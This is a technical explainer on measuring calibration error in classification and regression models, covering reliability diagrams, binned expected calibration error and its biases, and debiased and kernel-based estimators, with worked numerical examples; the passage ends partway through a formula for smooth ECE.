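# Calibration error for predictive uncertainty in classification and regression, and why to report it with ranking metrics

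## What does it mean for a stated uncertainty to be calibrated?

A forecaster or model is calibrated when the probabilities it states match how often the predicted events happen. For example, claims made with 80% confidence come true 80% of the time. Meteorologists and statisticians developed the idea to judge weather forecasts, and machine-learning researchers now apply it to any model that attaches an uncertainty to its predictions. A classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list, may label a photograph "dog" with a probability of 90%. A regression model, which predicts a number, may estimate the distance to a parked car as 20 metres, plus or minus 2.

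People and machines act on stated uncertainties. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the examples of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle detector has low confidence, and a diagnostic network that should refer a patient to a doctor when it is unsure. Such rules can fail because the stated confidence is too high or too low, as when predictions made at 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time. They can also fail because the confidence doesn't separate good predictions from bad ones, so the network refers easy cases to the doctor and keeps the hard ones. Calibration error measures the first problem and ranking metrics measure the second, and a model can do well on either while doing badly on the other.

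### The forms a stated uncertainty takes

When a question has a fixed set of answers, the natural way to state uncertainty is to give a probability for each answer. A classifier of dogs, cats and foxes might output 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The probability of the class it predicts, here 0.90, is its confidence. If there are two answers, one probability is enough. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, observed that a single probability of rain fully describes a forecaster's uncertainty about rain, whereas a quantity such as tomorrow's highest temperature requires a probability distribution.

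"20 metres, plus or minus 2" is an incomplete statement because it doesn't specify how often the true distance lies between 18 and 22 metres. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, made the same complaint about forecasts of a high "between 63 and 67 degrees", since the probability of that range could be 0.50, 0.99 or almost anything else. A prediction interval combines a range with a nominal level, which is the share of cases in which the range should contain the true value.

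Many regression models output a predicted mean and a standard deviation σ instead. If the mean is 20 metres, σ is 2 metres and the errors follow a normal distribution, these values determine an interval at every level, such as 18.7 to 21.3 metres at 50%, 18 to 22 at 68% and 16.1 to 23.9 at 95%. Without the normal assumption, σ gives only the typical size of the error. A full predictive distribution gives a probability for every range and can take any shape. For example, a model that cannot tell a small car nearby from a large one further away can put half its probability around 20 metres and half around 30, which a mean and σ cannot express.

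### Calibration, overconfidence and underconfidence

The statistician A. P. Dawid gave the standard definition. A forecaster is well calibrated, according to Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, if rain falls in the long run on 30% of the days to which the forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other value. For classifiers, Guo and colleagues write the condition as

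P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1,

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, one expects 80 to be right.

Similarly, intervals are calibrated if their coverage, the share of true values that fall inside them, equals the nominal level. If the distance model gives a range of plus or minus 2 metres as a 68% interval, then about 680 of 1,000 such intervals should contain the true distance.

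A model is overconfident when its stated probabilities are higher than the observed frequencies, for example when its 90% predictions are right 75% of the time or its 95% intervals contain 80% of the true values. It is underconfident when its stated probabilities are too low. Anyone who knows the direction and size of the discrepancy can correct for it. Dawid mentions the common suggestion that, if rain follows only 20% of a forecaster's "30%" statements, the listener should take 30 to mean 20. Recalibration does this systematically by adjusting a trained model's stated uncertainties on labelled data held back from training.

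A model can be overconfident on some data and underconfident on other data, because calibration depends on both the model and the data. The language models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tended to be overconfident on logical reasoning questions from a law school admission test and underconfident on an easier set of science questions. Their stated confidence changed too little with the difficulty of the questions.

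### Why one case is never enough

If a classifier labels a photograph "dog" at 90%, the photograph either shows a dog or does not, and neither outcome matches or refutes 0.9. We also can't look up the true probability for that one photograph. Dawid discusses an earlier attempt to define the true probability of rain on a given day as the frequency of rain on all days identical to it in every relevant respect. He doubted that anyone could select such days in practice, or that different forecasters would agree on the selection. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, suppose that each outcome comes from a true distribution, but they treat that distribution as hypothetical and evaluate forecasts using only the forecasts and outcomes.

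Calibration therefore has to be checked over groups of cases that received the same statement, which makes it a weaker requirement than it first appears. Suppose a classifier assigns 90% confidence to its labels for 100 photographs, 80 sharp and 20 blurred. If it labels all the sharp ones and half of the blurred ones correctly, it is right 90 times and passes the check, although 90% was too low for every sharp photograph and much too high for every blurred one. Dawid gives a similar example in which each day's forecast is, in effect, the frequency of rain so far. These forecasts are calibrated over all days, but if wet days tend to follow wet days, they are not calibrated over the days after rain.

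Evaluators must also choose the groups using only information that was available before the outcome. An evaluator who could select days after seeing the weather could produce any frequency. A classifier's confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, so hardly any two predictions share exactly the same one, and the condition of Guo and colleagues is impossible to compute from a finite sample. Evaluators therefore pool predictions with similar confidence, or fit a smooth curve through them. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *V-ECE* that the frequency of each class given the model's output is never observed and has to be estimated.

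### Accuracy, calibration, sharpness and ranking

Accuracy is how often a classifier's predictions are right or, for a regression model, how small the errors are. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. A ConvNeXt network was right on 86.2% of the images and an older Vision Transformer on 81.8%.

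The same two networks ranked in the opposite order on calibration. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, taken over groups of predictions with similar confidence, was 0.094 for ConvNeXt and 0.038 for the Vision Transformer. The more accurate network was underconfident, meaning it was right more often than its probabilities implied.

Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are, whatever the outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues illustrate it with two imaginary forecasters. Each day's outcome comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, where μ is drawn anew each day from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ and states the outcome's distribution exactly. The climatological forecaster knows only the long-run record and states a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2 every day. Both forecasters' 90% intervals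 cover 90% of the outcomes, but the ideal forecaster's are 3.3 units wide and the climatological forecaster's are 4.7. A forecaster can make intervals as narrow as they like by ignoring the facts, so sharpness has no value alone. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

A model ranks its predictions well if it gives more uncertainty to the ones that turn out worse. Suppose a classifier has confidence 0.99 whenever it is right and 0.98 whenever it is wrong. Its ranking is perfect, so a user who discards the less confident predictions removes every mistake. But if it is wrong on four images in ten, its confidence is far too high. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and always reports 0.80 is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which predictions to check. Doubling every σ of a regression model can also ruin its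 calibration without changing the ranking of its predictions. If its 68% intervals were right before, they now contain about 95% of the true values.

A proper score is a loss for probabilistic predictions whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true distribution. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated rain probability x and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). If the true probability is p, the expected score is (x − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest at x = p.

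### Reading a reliability diagram and a coverage plot

A reliability diagram shows how well a classifier is calibrated. It groups the test predictions into bins by confidence, often ten or fifteen, and plots the share of correct predictions in each bin against the bin's average confidence. If the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 holds 200 predictions with an average confidence of 0.86, and 150 of them are correct, its point sits at (0.86, 0.75). Points fall on the diagonal where the model is calibrated, below it where the model is overconfident, and above it where the model is underconfident. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) recommends the diagram over a single summary number because it shows where in the confidence range the model is miscalibrated and in which direction.

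Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram doesn't show how many predictions are in each bin. A large gap at 0.3 may come from six images out of ten thousand. A histogram of the confidences, such as those above the first two diagrams in their paper, shows how many predictions fall at each confidence level.

A coverage plot similarly shows calibration for intervals. The horizontal axis shows the nominal level, and the vertical axis shows the actual coverage of the model's intervals at that level. Perfect calibration again lies on the diagonal. A curve below it means the intervals are too narrow (overconfidence), and a curve above it means they are too wide.

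Murphy and Winkler collected real data for both kinds of picture at the Denver office of the US National Weather Service, where four experienced forecasters predicted high and low temperatures from August 1972 to March 1973. Two forecasters chose ranges, of any width, that they believed had a 50% and a 75% chance of containing the temperature. The other two gave probabilities for fixed ranges 5 and 9 degrees Fahrenheit wide, centred on their best estimate.

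| Type of forecast | Stated probability | Share of temperatures inside |
|---|---|---|
| Free width, 50% level | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Free width, 75% level | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Fixed width, 5 degrees | 0.60 on average | 0.46 |
| Fixed width, 9 degrees | 0.80 on average | 0.66 |

The free-width rows give two points on a coverage plot, both slightly below the diagonal. With 132 forecasts, chance could easily explain a shortfall of this size. The fixed-width forecasters, who made 122 forecasts, were clearly overconfident. Grouping their 5-degree forecasts by stated probability gives a rough, uneven reliability diagram. The temperature fell inside the interval on half of the 24 occasions when they stated 0.70 and on all 8 occasions when they stated 0.80, but eight cases are too few to conclude that they were underconfident at 0.80.

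A coverage plot can also make forecasts look better than they are, because each point averages over all cases and opposite errors cancel. Gneiting and colleagues discuss a forecaster who, at random, predicts half a unit too high, half a unit too low, or with the right centre but too wide a spread. Every forecast is wrong, but the share of outcomes below each stated quantile (the value that the outcome should stay under with a given probability) is always within 0.32 percentage points of that probability.

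### From weather forecasts to neural networks

Weather forecasting was a natural place for the study of calibration to begin, because forecasters face a similar question every day and learn the answer the next. Specialists long credited W. E. Cooke's 1906 work with the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in weather forecasts, though Murphy (1998), in *The early history of probability forecasts*, reported that parts of the reasoning were older. The National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities across the United States in 1965. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from accumulated experience that forecasters could state such probabilities reliably.

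Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another, and who learns each outcome before making the next forecast, must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. He regarded the result as an embarrassment for the theory, since real forecasters are rarely well calibrated and no sensible one would be certain of it. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, described a calibrated forecaster as one whose predictions people can take at face value, and noted that someone who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated but useless. They introduced refinement to compare calibrated forecasters. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if adding random noise to A's predictions can reproduce B's.

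Research from 2005 found that neural networks gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. The expected calibration error, now the usual summary number for classifiers, dates from 2015. In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a small network designed in the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. LeNet's confidence roughly matched its accuracy, while the ResNet was more accurate but much too confident. They explain that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by raising its confidence. In one training run, the error on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse.

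The standard description of deep networks as overconfident is now out of date for image classifiers. Hekler and colleagues found that ConvNeXt and two other recent designs are underconfident on ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs for the same classes, calibration error was 0.016 to 0.051 higher than on ImageNet for older networks and 0.022 to 0.037 lower for the recent ones. Harder images raise confidence relative to accuracy, which makes overconfident models worse calibrated and underconfident ones better calibrated.

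## How is calibration error defined for a classifier?

A reliability diagram shows the gap between confidence and accuracy for each bin. Calibration error combines these gaps into one number. The result depends on how evaluators measure the size of each gap and which of the classifier's probabilities they check, so two papers can report different calibration errors for the same model.

### The population quantity

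Berta and colleagues write the calibration error of a classifier f as

CE = E[d(f(X), C)], where C = E[Y | f(X)].

X is an input from the distribution of cases the model is used on, and the output f(X) is a list of probabilities, one per class, that add up to 1. Y is the true class, written as a list with a 1 for that class and a 0 for every other, so if the classes are dog, cat and fox, a cat is (0, 1, 0). C is the average of Y over all inputs that receive the same output f(X), which gives the share of each class among those inputs. The function d measures how far f(X) is from C and equals zero when they agree. E averages d over all inputs, so outputs that the model gives often count for more.

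*Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which a model sorts ten cases into three classes. The model outputs (0.9, 0.1, 0.0) for four cases, of which three belong to class 1 and one to class 2, so C is (0.75, 0.25, 0.00). It outputs (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for the other six, of which one belongs to class 1, three to class 2 and two to class 3, so C is (0.17, 0.50, 0.33). If d is the sum of the absolute differences, the distance is 0.30 for the first output and 0.87 for the second, and the calibration error is 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.87 = 0.64.

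C is the frequency among cases with the same output, which can differ from the true probability for any one input. In two of the six cases, the features give class 1 a 50% chance, and in the other four they rule it out. The model gives all six the same output, so the definition compares that output with the average chance across the six, which is 17%.

### L1, squared and maximum versions

For a yes-or-no question such as whether it will rain, f(X) and C reduce to single numbers. f(X) is the stated probability of rain, and C is how often it rains when that probability is stated. The L1 calibration error is the average absolute difference between them, E|f(X) − C|, so a value of 0.07 means that the stated probabilities differ from the frequencies by 7 percentage points on average.

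The squared version, E[(f(X) − C)²], gives more weight to large gaps. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, take its square root, which puts the result back on the scale of a probability. Without the root, a gap of 0.1 everywhere gives an error of only 0.01. The Brier score equals the squared calibration error plus a term for how poorly the predictions separate the outcomes. In the ten-case example, the Brier score is 0.71, of which 0.19 is squared calibration error.

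The maximum version is the largest gap at any output. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. The three versions belong to one family,

(E|f(X) − C|^p)^(1/p),

with p equal to 1, 2 or infinity, which Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, list as the typical choices. For a given model the value never falls as p rises, so the L1 error is at most the root-mean-square error, which is at most the maximum.

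When f(X) is the whole list of class probabilities, the L1 version adds up the gaps over the classes. Probability wrongly given to one class is missing from another, so the sum counts it twice. Some authors therefore halve the sum and call the result the total variation distance. In the ten-case example, this turns 0.64 into 0.32.

### Which probabilities have to be right

A rain forecast contains one probability to check, but a classifier with a hundred classes states a hundred. Top-class calibration checks only the confidence, the probability of the predicted class. This is the condition of Guo and colleagues from the previous section. Per-class calibration checks each class separately. Among all inputs to which the model gives a 10% chance of "fox", 10% should be foxes, whether or not "fox" was the prediction:

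P(Y = k | f_k(X) = s) = s for every class k and every probability s,

where f_k(X) is the probability that the model gives to class k. Full-vector calibration requires the whole list to be right at once. Among all inputs that receive the list q, the share of each class k must equal its entry q_k:

P(Y = k | f(X) = q) = q_k for every class k and every list q.

Terms vary between papers. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists "confidence" and "top-label" as names for the top-class version, and "joint", "full", "canonical" and "strong" as names for the full-vector version.

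A model can be calibrated for its top class and for each class separately but not for the full probability vector. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) constructs such a model, with three classes and six different outputs that occur equally often.

| Class 1 (stated → observed) | Class 2 (stated → observed) | Class 3 (stated → observed) |
|---|---|---|
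| 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.6 |
| 0.1 → 0.0 | 0.6 → 0.7 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.6 |
| 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.6 → 0.5 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| 0.6 → 0.7 | 0.1 → 0.0 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| 0.6 → 0.5 | 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.1 → 0.1 |

The confidence is always 0.6. The predicted class is right with frequencies 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5, which average 0.6, so the top-class error is zero. The per-class errors are also zero. For example, the first two rows give class 1 a probability of 0.1, and its frequencies in those rows are 0.2 and 0.0, which average 0.1. But in every row, two of the three probabilities are off by 0.1, so the full-vector L1 error is 0.2.

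The full-vector calibration error can be much larger than the top-class and per-class errors. In *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, Gruber and Buettner proved that for any model whose outputs cover every possible list of probabilities, some data distribution makes the top-class and per-class errors zero while the root-mean-square error of the full vector is at least √(0.99 − 1/n), where n is the number of classes. With ten classes this bound is 0.94, and the largest possible error is 1.41. The proof does not show how often real models come close to this case.

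The full list of probabilities matters when a decision depends on the less likely classes. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah, 2019) gives the example of a model that predicts probabilities for four grades of tumour, from least to most aggressive. The outputs (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3) both predict grade 1 with confidence 0.5, but the probability of grade 3 or 4 is 0.2 in the first and 0.4 in the second, which could change the treatment. A top-class check puts both outputs in one group and tests only whether grade 1 is correct half the time.

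The top-class check can also mislead a user about the predicted class. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) describes a model that diagnoses half of its patients with disease 1 and the other half with disease 2, always with confidence 0.6. The first diagnosis is right 20% of the time and the second 100%, so overall the model is right 60% of the time and its top-class error is zero, even though 0.6 is far from the accuracy of either diagnosis. Gupta and Ramdas argue that the evaluator should group predictions by predicted class as well as by confidence, because the patient hears both. The error is then 0.4.

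They found a milder form of this in a real network, a ResNet-50 on the ten-class image dataset CIFAR-10. Among predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, accuracy almost matched the average confidence of 0.545. Within that group, however, accuracy was about 0.2 for one predicted class and about 0.9 for another. Across four networks, grouping predictions by predicted class often made the measured calibration error two to three times as large.

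Recalibration can also fix the probabilities for the top class but leave those for individual classes wrong. In *Beyond temperature scaling*, Kull, Perello-Nieto and colleagues (2019) recalibrated another CIFAR-10 network with temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number to make all the probabilities more or less extreme. The top-class calibration error fell from 0.045 to 0.008, but the probabilities for one class still differed from its observed frequency in the same direction in every bin, because a single number cannot correct each class differently.

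Stricter checks need more data. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of samples needed to tell a perfectly calibrated model from one that is far from full-vector calibration grows exponentially with the number of classes. Gupta and Ramdas consider the full-vector condition infeasible to verify with as few as four or five classes. The condition may also be stricter than practice requires, according to *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (2023). Most evaluations therefore report the top-class error, which is reasonable when the user only decides whether to accept the predicted label but a poor choice when the runner-up class could change the decision.

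Per-class calibration is usually the stricter of the two practical checks, but it doesn't guarantee top-class calibration. Gruber and Buettner state that a zero per-class error implies a zero top-class error, but a 40-case example from Silva Filho and colleagues contradicts this. All of its per-class probabilities match the observed frequencies, yet the 20 predictions with confidence 0.4 are right 7 times instead of 8. The per-class check of "0.4 for class 1" also includes cases where another class had the highest probability, and these make up for the shortfall.

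### The binned expected calibration error

In 2015, Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, introduced the expected calibration error (ECE) for problems with two classes. They sorted the predictions into ten bins by the stated probability of the positive class, and compared the average probability in each bin with the share of positive cases. Guo and colleagues adapted the measure to many classes by using confidence and accuracy instead, and this binned ECE became the standard one. To compute it:

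1. Run the classifier on n labelled test cases, and note for each one the confidence and whether the predicted class is right.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into M bins of equal width, and place each prediction in a bin B_m according to its confidence. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins.
3. In each bin, compute the average confidence, conf(B_m), and the share of correct predictions, acc(B_m).
4. Take the absolute difference between the two.
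5. Average the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|,

where |B_m| is the number of predictions in the bin. The binned ECE estimates the L1 error of the top class. The largest difference in step 4, the maximum calibration error, estimates the maximum version. Pooling predictions with different confidences introduces errors of its own, which the next section examines.

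Measuring calibration on the predicted class instead of the positive class can change the ECE even with two classes. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 10% chance of a disease and 20 of them have it, and gives another 100 patients a 90% chance and all of them have it. In the version of Naeini and colleagues, both bins are off by 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1. In the version of Guo and colleagues, the model predicts "healthy" with confidence 0.9 for the first group and is right 80 times, and predicts "ill" with confidence 0.9 for the second and is right 100 times. All 200 predictions fall in the same bin, where the accuracy is 0.9, so the ECE is zero. The example shows that the top-class condition is weaker than the full-vector condition even with two classes, although Vaicenavicius and colleagues and Silva Filho and colleagues describe them as equivalent in that case.

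### A worked example

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 430 | 0.86 | +0.09 | 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 225 | 0.75 | +0.05 | 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 130 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.07. The weighted average of the squared gaps is 0.5 × 0.0081 + 0.3 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.0025 = 0.0053, so the root-mean-square calibration error is 0.073. The maximum gap is 0.09.

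The maximum calibration error does not weight bins by how many predictions they hold. If the classifier makes one more prediction, with confidence 0.30, and it is correct, the new bin has a gap of 0.70. The maximum calibration error then rises from 0.09 to 0.70, while the ECE stays at about 0.07. An evaluator concerned with one range of confidence can instead average the gaps over that range only, as the framework of Vaicenavicius and colleagues allows. In the example, this average is 0.09 for predictions with confidence above 0.9.

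### Overconfidence and underconfidence

The ECE of 0.07 does not show whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident. It is overconfident at 0.95 and 0.80, which contributes 0.045 + 0.015 = 0.06, and underconfident at 0.60, which contributes 0.01.

Berta and colleagues proved that the L1 error always splits in this way. For a model with two classes, let s be +1 when the stated probability f(X) of class 1 is above one half and −1 when it is below, so that s indicates which class the model favours. Let (a)₊ stand for a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. The two parts are

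overconfidence = E[(s · (f(X) − C))₊]

underconfidence = E[(s · (C − f(X)))₊],

and they add up to E|f(X) − C|, provided that the model never states exactly one half. The factor s is necessary because a probability can be too low and still be overconfident. If a model gives rain a 20% chance and it rains 30% of the time, the model favours "dry" at 80% when the frequency is only 70%. With more than two classes, Berta and colleagues apply the split to the top class, treating the predicted class as one outcome and all the others as the alternative.

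A simpler check compares average confidence with overall accuracy. In the example, average confidence is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.835, and accuracy is 785/1,000 = 0.785. The difference is only 0.05 because it subtracts the underconfidence from the overconfidence (0.06 − 0.01), whereas the ECE adds them. The two measures agree only if every gap has the same direction. If 180 of the 200 predictions at 0.60 were correct, accuracy would be 0.835 and the difference would be zero, but the ECE would rise to 0.12.

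Errors can cancel between groups of data in the same way. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of tissue images from several medical centres, computed the ECE on each held-out part of the data and averaged the results. It avoided pooling the parts because cancer was more common in some than in others, and pooling would have let overestimates in one part cancel underestimates in another.

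### What the number tells a user

An ECE of 0.07 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 7 percentage points on average, with each prediction weighted equally. Widmann and colleagues object that calibration errors have no meaningful unit or scale. The L1 error of the top class does have a unit, percentage points of probability, but they are right about the scale, because you can't tell from the number alone whether 7 points is a lot.

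A gap of the same size matters more at some confidence levels than at others. A user who accepts the 500 predictions at 0.95 without checking them expects 25 mistakes and gets 70, almost three times as many. At 0.60, the user expects 80 mistakes and gets 70. The reliability diagram and the split into over- and underconfidence distinguish these two cases, but the ECE doesn't. A model can also have a low ECE without being informative, like the forecaster who every day gives the long-run frequency of rain.

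The ECE also can't correct a single prediction. An ECE of 7 points doesn't mean that each confidence is 7 points too high, or that the true chance lies within 7 points of it. For a confidence of 0.95, the table shows that such predictions are right 86% of the time, but that is the frequency for a group of 500, which may mix easy and hard cases.

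## How accurately can a test set reveal a classifier's calibration error?

Calibration error is defined over all the cases a model might meet, but an evaluator has only a test set. If a classifier is right 86% of the time when it states 0.95, a sample of 500 such predictions may contain 420 or 440 correct predictions instead of 430. The binned ECE counts these chance differences as miscalibration. Pooling predictions with different confidences can instead hide real miscalibration.

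### Why a calibrated model gets a positive ECE

Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated, so its true calibration error is zero. An evaluator sorts n test predictions by confidence and divides them into M equal-mass bins, which hold n/M predictions each. The share of correct predictions in a bin then differs from the average confidence only by chance. If the classifier's accuracy is a, the standard deviation of the difference is about

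√(a(1 − a)M / n),

as for the share of heads in n/M tosses of a biased coin. The difference is as likely to be positive as negative, but the ECE uses its absolute value, so a surplus in one bin can't offset a shortfall in another. For a normal variable with mean zero, the average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. The expected ECE of the calibrated classifier is therefore about

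√(2a(1 − a)M / (πn)).

With 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier with an accuracy of 0.9 has an average measured calibration error of 0.029 on 1,000 test points and 0.009 on 10,000. Ten times as much data reduces this false error only by a factor of about 3, and four times as many bins double it.

The formula treats every bin as if its accuracy were a. Measured accuracy fluctuates less in bins where the true accuracy is near 1, so when confidence varies, the expected ECE is lower than the formula gives. If half of the predictions have confidence 0.99 and half 0.81, the average is still 0.90, but the expected ECE for 1,000 points falls from 0.029 to 0.024.

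The overstatement shrinks as the true error grows. In the same setting of 1,000 points and 15 bins, a classifier with accuracy 0.9 and confidence 0.92 in every bin has a true error of 0.02 and an expected ECE of 0.034. At confidence 0.95, the true error is 0.05 and the expected ECE is only 0.053, because chance rarely reverses the sign of so large a gap. The binned ECE is thus least reliable for well-calibrated models, including most recently recalibrated ones.

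### How a bin can hide miscalibration

Suppose the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 holds 100 predictions with confidence 0.82, of which 90 are right, and 100 with confidence 0.88, of which 80 are right. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so it adds nothing to the ECE, although confidence differs from accuracy by 0.08 in each group.

Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited test data, the binned error never exceeds the true error but can be far below it. For any choice of bins, they constructed a case in which the binned error is zero and the true root-mean-square error is at least 0.49.

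They also looked for the effect in a real ImageNet classifier with 64.3% accuracy. They recalibrated it on 20,000 images with Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve from old to new confidences, and measured the binned error on 25,000 others. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with more bins. Finer bins leave less room for cancellation, but they also contain fewer predictions, which increases the upward bias. A rise with the number of bins is evidence of hidden miscalibration only to the extent that it exceeds the increase in this bias.

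The two errors have opposite signs, so the binned ECE is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true calibration error. Futami and Fujisawa (2024) point out in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* that this holds even for the binned ECE's average over many test sets.

### Better binned estimates

Measuring an estimator's bias requires models with a known calibration error, which Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) simulated in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. For each of ten trained image classifiers, they fitted one smooth curve to the distribution of confidences and another to the accuracy at each confidence, then drew artificial test sets from the fitted curves. The curves determine the true root-mean-square calibration error, and the bias is the average estimate minus this true error.

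Equal-mass bins gave less bias than equal-width bins for every binned estimator tested. Networks trained on the CIFAR image datasets assign confidences close to 1 to most inputs, so equal-width bins put most predictions into the top bin and scatter a few over the lower ones. Those few add a lot of bias when the gaps between confidence and accuracy are squared, because noise adds about a(1 − a)/n to the total for each occupied bin with accuracy a, however few of the n test predictions it holds. A nearly empty bin with accuracy 0.5 adds about 0.25/n, roughly 25 times as much as a full bin with accuracy 0.99.

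Since the size of this noise is predictable, an evaluator can subtract it. The debiased estimator, which machine-learning researchers took over from meteorology, replaces the squared gap in each bin by

(conf − acc)² − acc(1 − acc) / (m − 1),

where m is the number of predictions in the bin. If a bin of 100 has an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.84, the squared gap is 0.0036 and the correction is 0.0014. This leaves 0.0022, which corresponds to a gap of 0.047 instead of 0.06. With an accuracy of 0.88 the result would be negative, which means that the gap is smaller than chance alone would typically produce. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of test cases this estimator needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, whereas the uncorrected estimate needs a number proportional to the bins. The formula above applies to squared gaps, but in tests on CIFAR-10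 and ImageNet they also estimated the L1 error more accurately than the usual binned ECE does.

The other improvement chooses the number of bins from the data. The monotonic sweep of Roelofs and colleagues starts with two equal-mass bins, adds one at a time until accuracy falls from any bin to the next, and then uses the previous number of bins. The method assumes that a model's accuracy should not fall as its confidence rises, so a drop suggests that the bins have become too small. On the simulated classifiers, the sweep's average absolute bias was about 30% lower than that of the debiased estimator with equal-mass bins, although the debiased estimator was better for perfectly calibrated models. However, accuracy increased with confidence in all the simulations, so the comparison doesn't show how the sweep performs when a real model violates this assumption.

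The choice of estimator can change which recalibration method is selected. For each of the ten classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues picked the best of three recalibration methods, first according to the standard ECE and then according to the sweep. They compared each choice with the one based on smooth curves fitted to the data. The ECE led to the same choice as the curves for three classifiers, and the sweep did for seven.

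Better binning can't make up for too little test data. In another simulation, with a 5% false alarm rate, detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 test cases. With fewer than 500 cases, only errors above 10% could be detected reliably.

How many bins are best? Futami and Fujisawa answered this for the L1 error of two-class models by bounding both kinds of bias. If the frequency of the outcome changes by at most L times the change in the stated probability, then for B equal-width bins the expected distance between the estimate and the true error is at most

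(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2 / n).

The first term comes from pooling different predictions in the same bin and falls as the number of bins B grows. The second comes from the finite test set and rises with B. Their sum is smallest when B grows in proportion to the cube root of the test set size n. The bound then shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data. Equal-mass bins give the same rate.

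With L = 1, the best number of bins is about 23 for 1,000 test cases and 49 for 10,000. The bound is then 0.27 and 0.12, respectively, which is larger than most calibration errors worth measuring. It is therefore more useful for showing how fast the error shrinks as the test set grows than for its numerical values. Futami and Fujisawa also showed that their rate for binning doesn't improve when the true curve is smoother, because binning treats all predictions in a bin as identical whatever the curve's shape.

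### Estimates without bins

A kernel estimator gives each prediction its own neighbourhood. To estimate how often the outcome occurs at a stated probability f_i, it averages the outcomes y_j of the other test cases, weighted by how close their predictions f_j are:

Ĉ(f_i) = Σ_j K_h(f_i, f_j) y_j / Σ_j K_h(f_i, f_j), with j ≠ i.

K_h is the weight, and the bandwidth h determines how quickly it falls with distance. The calibration error is the average distance between f_i and Ĉ(f_i). The method also works when f_i is a full list of class probabilities, for which bins become impractical. The evaluator must choose a bandwidth instead of bins, as *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) observes, and this choice affects the estimate. In the simulations of Roelofs and colleagues, a kernel estimator had the least bias for perfectly calibrated models but by far the most for realistic ones.

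Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced, smooths the residuals y − f, the differences between outcome and stated probability, instead of the outcomes. For two classes it is

smECE_σ = ∫ |(1/n) Σ_i K_σ(t − f_i)(y_i − f_i)| dt,

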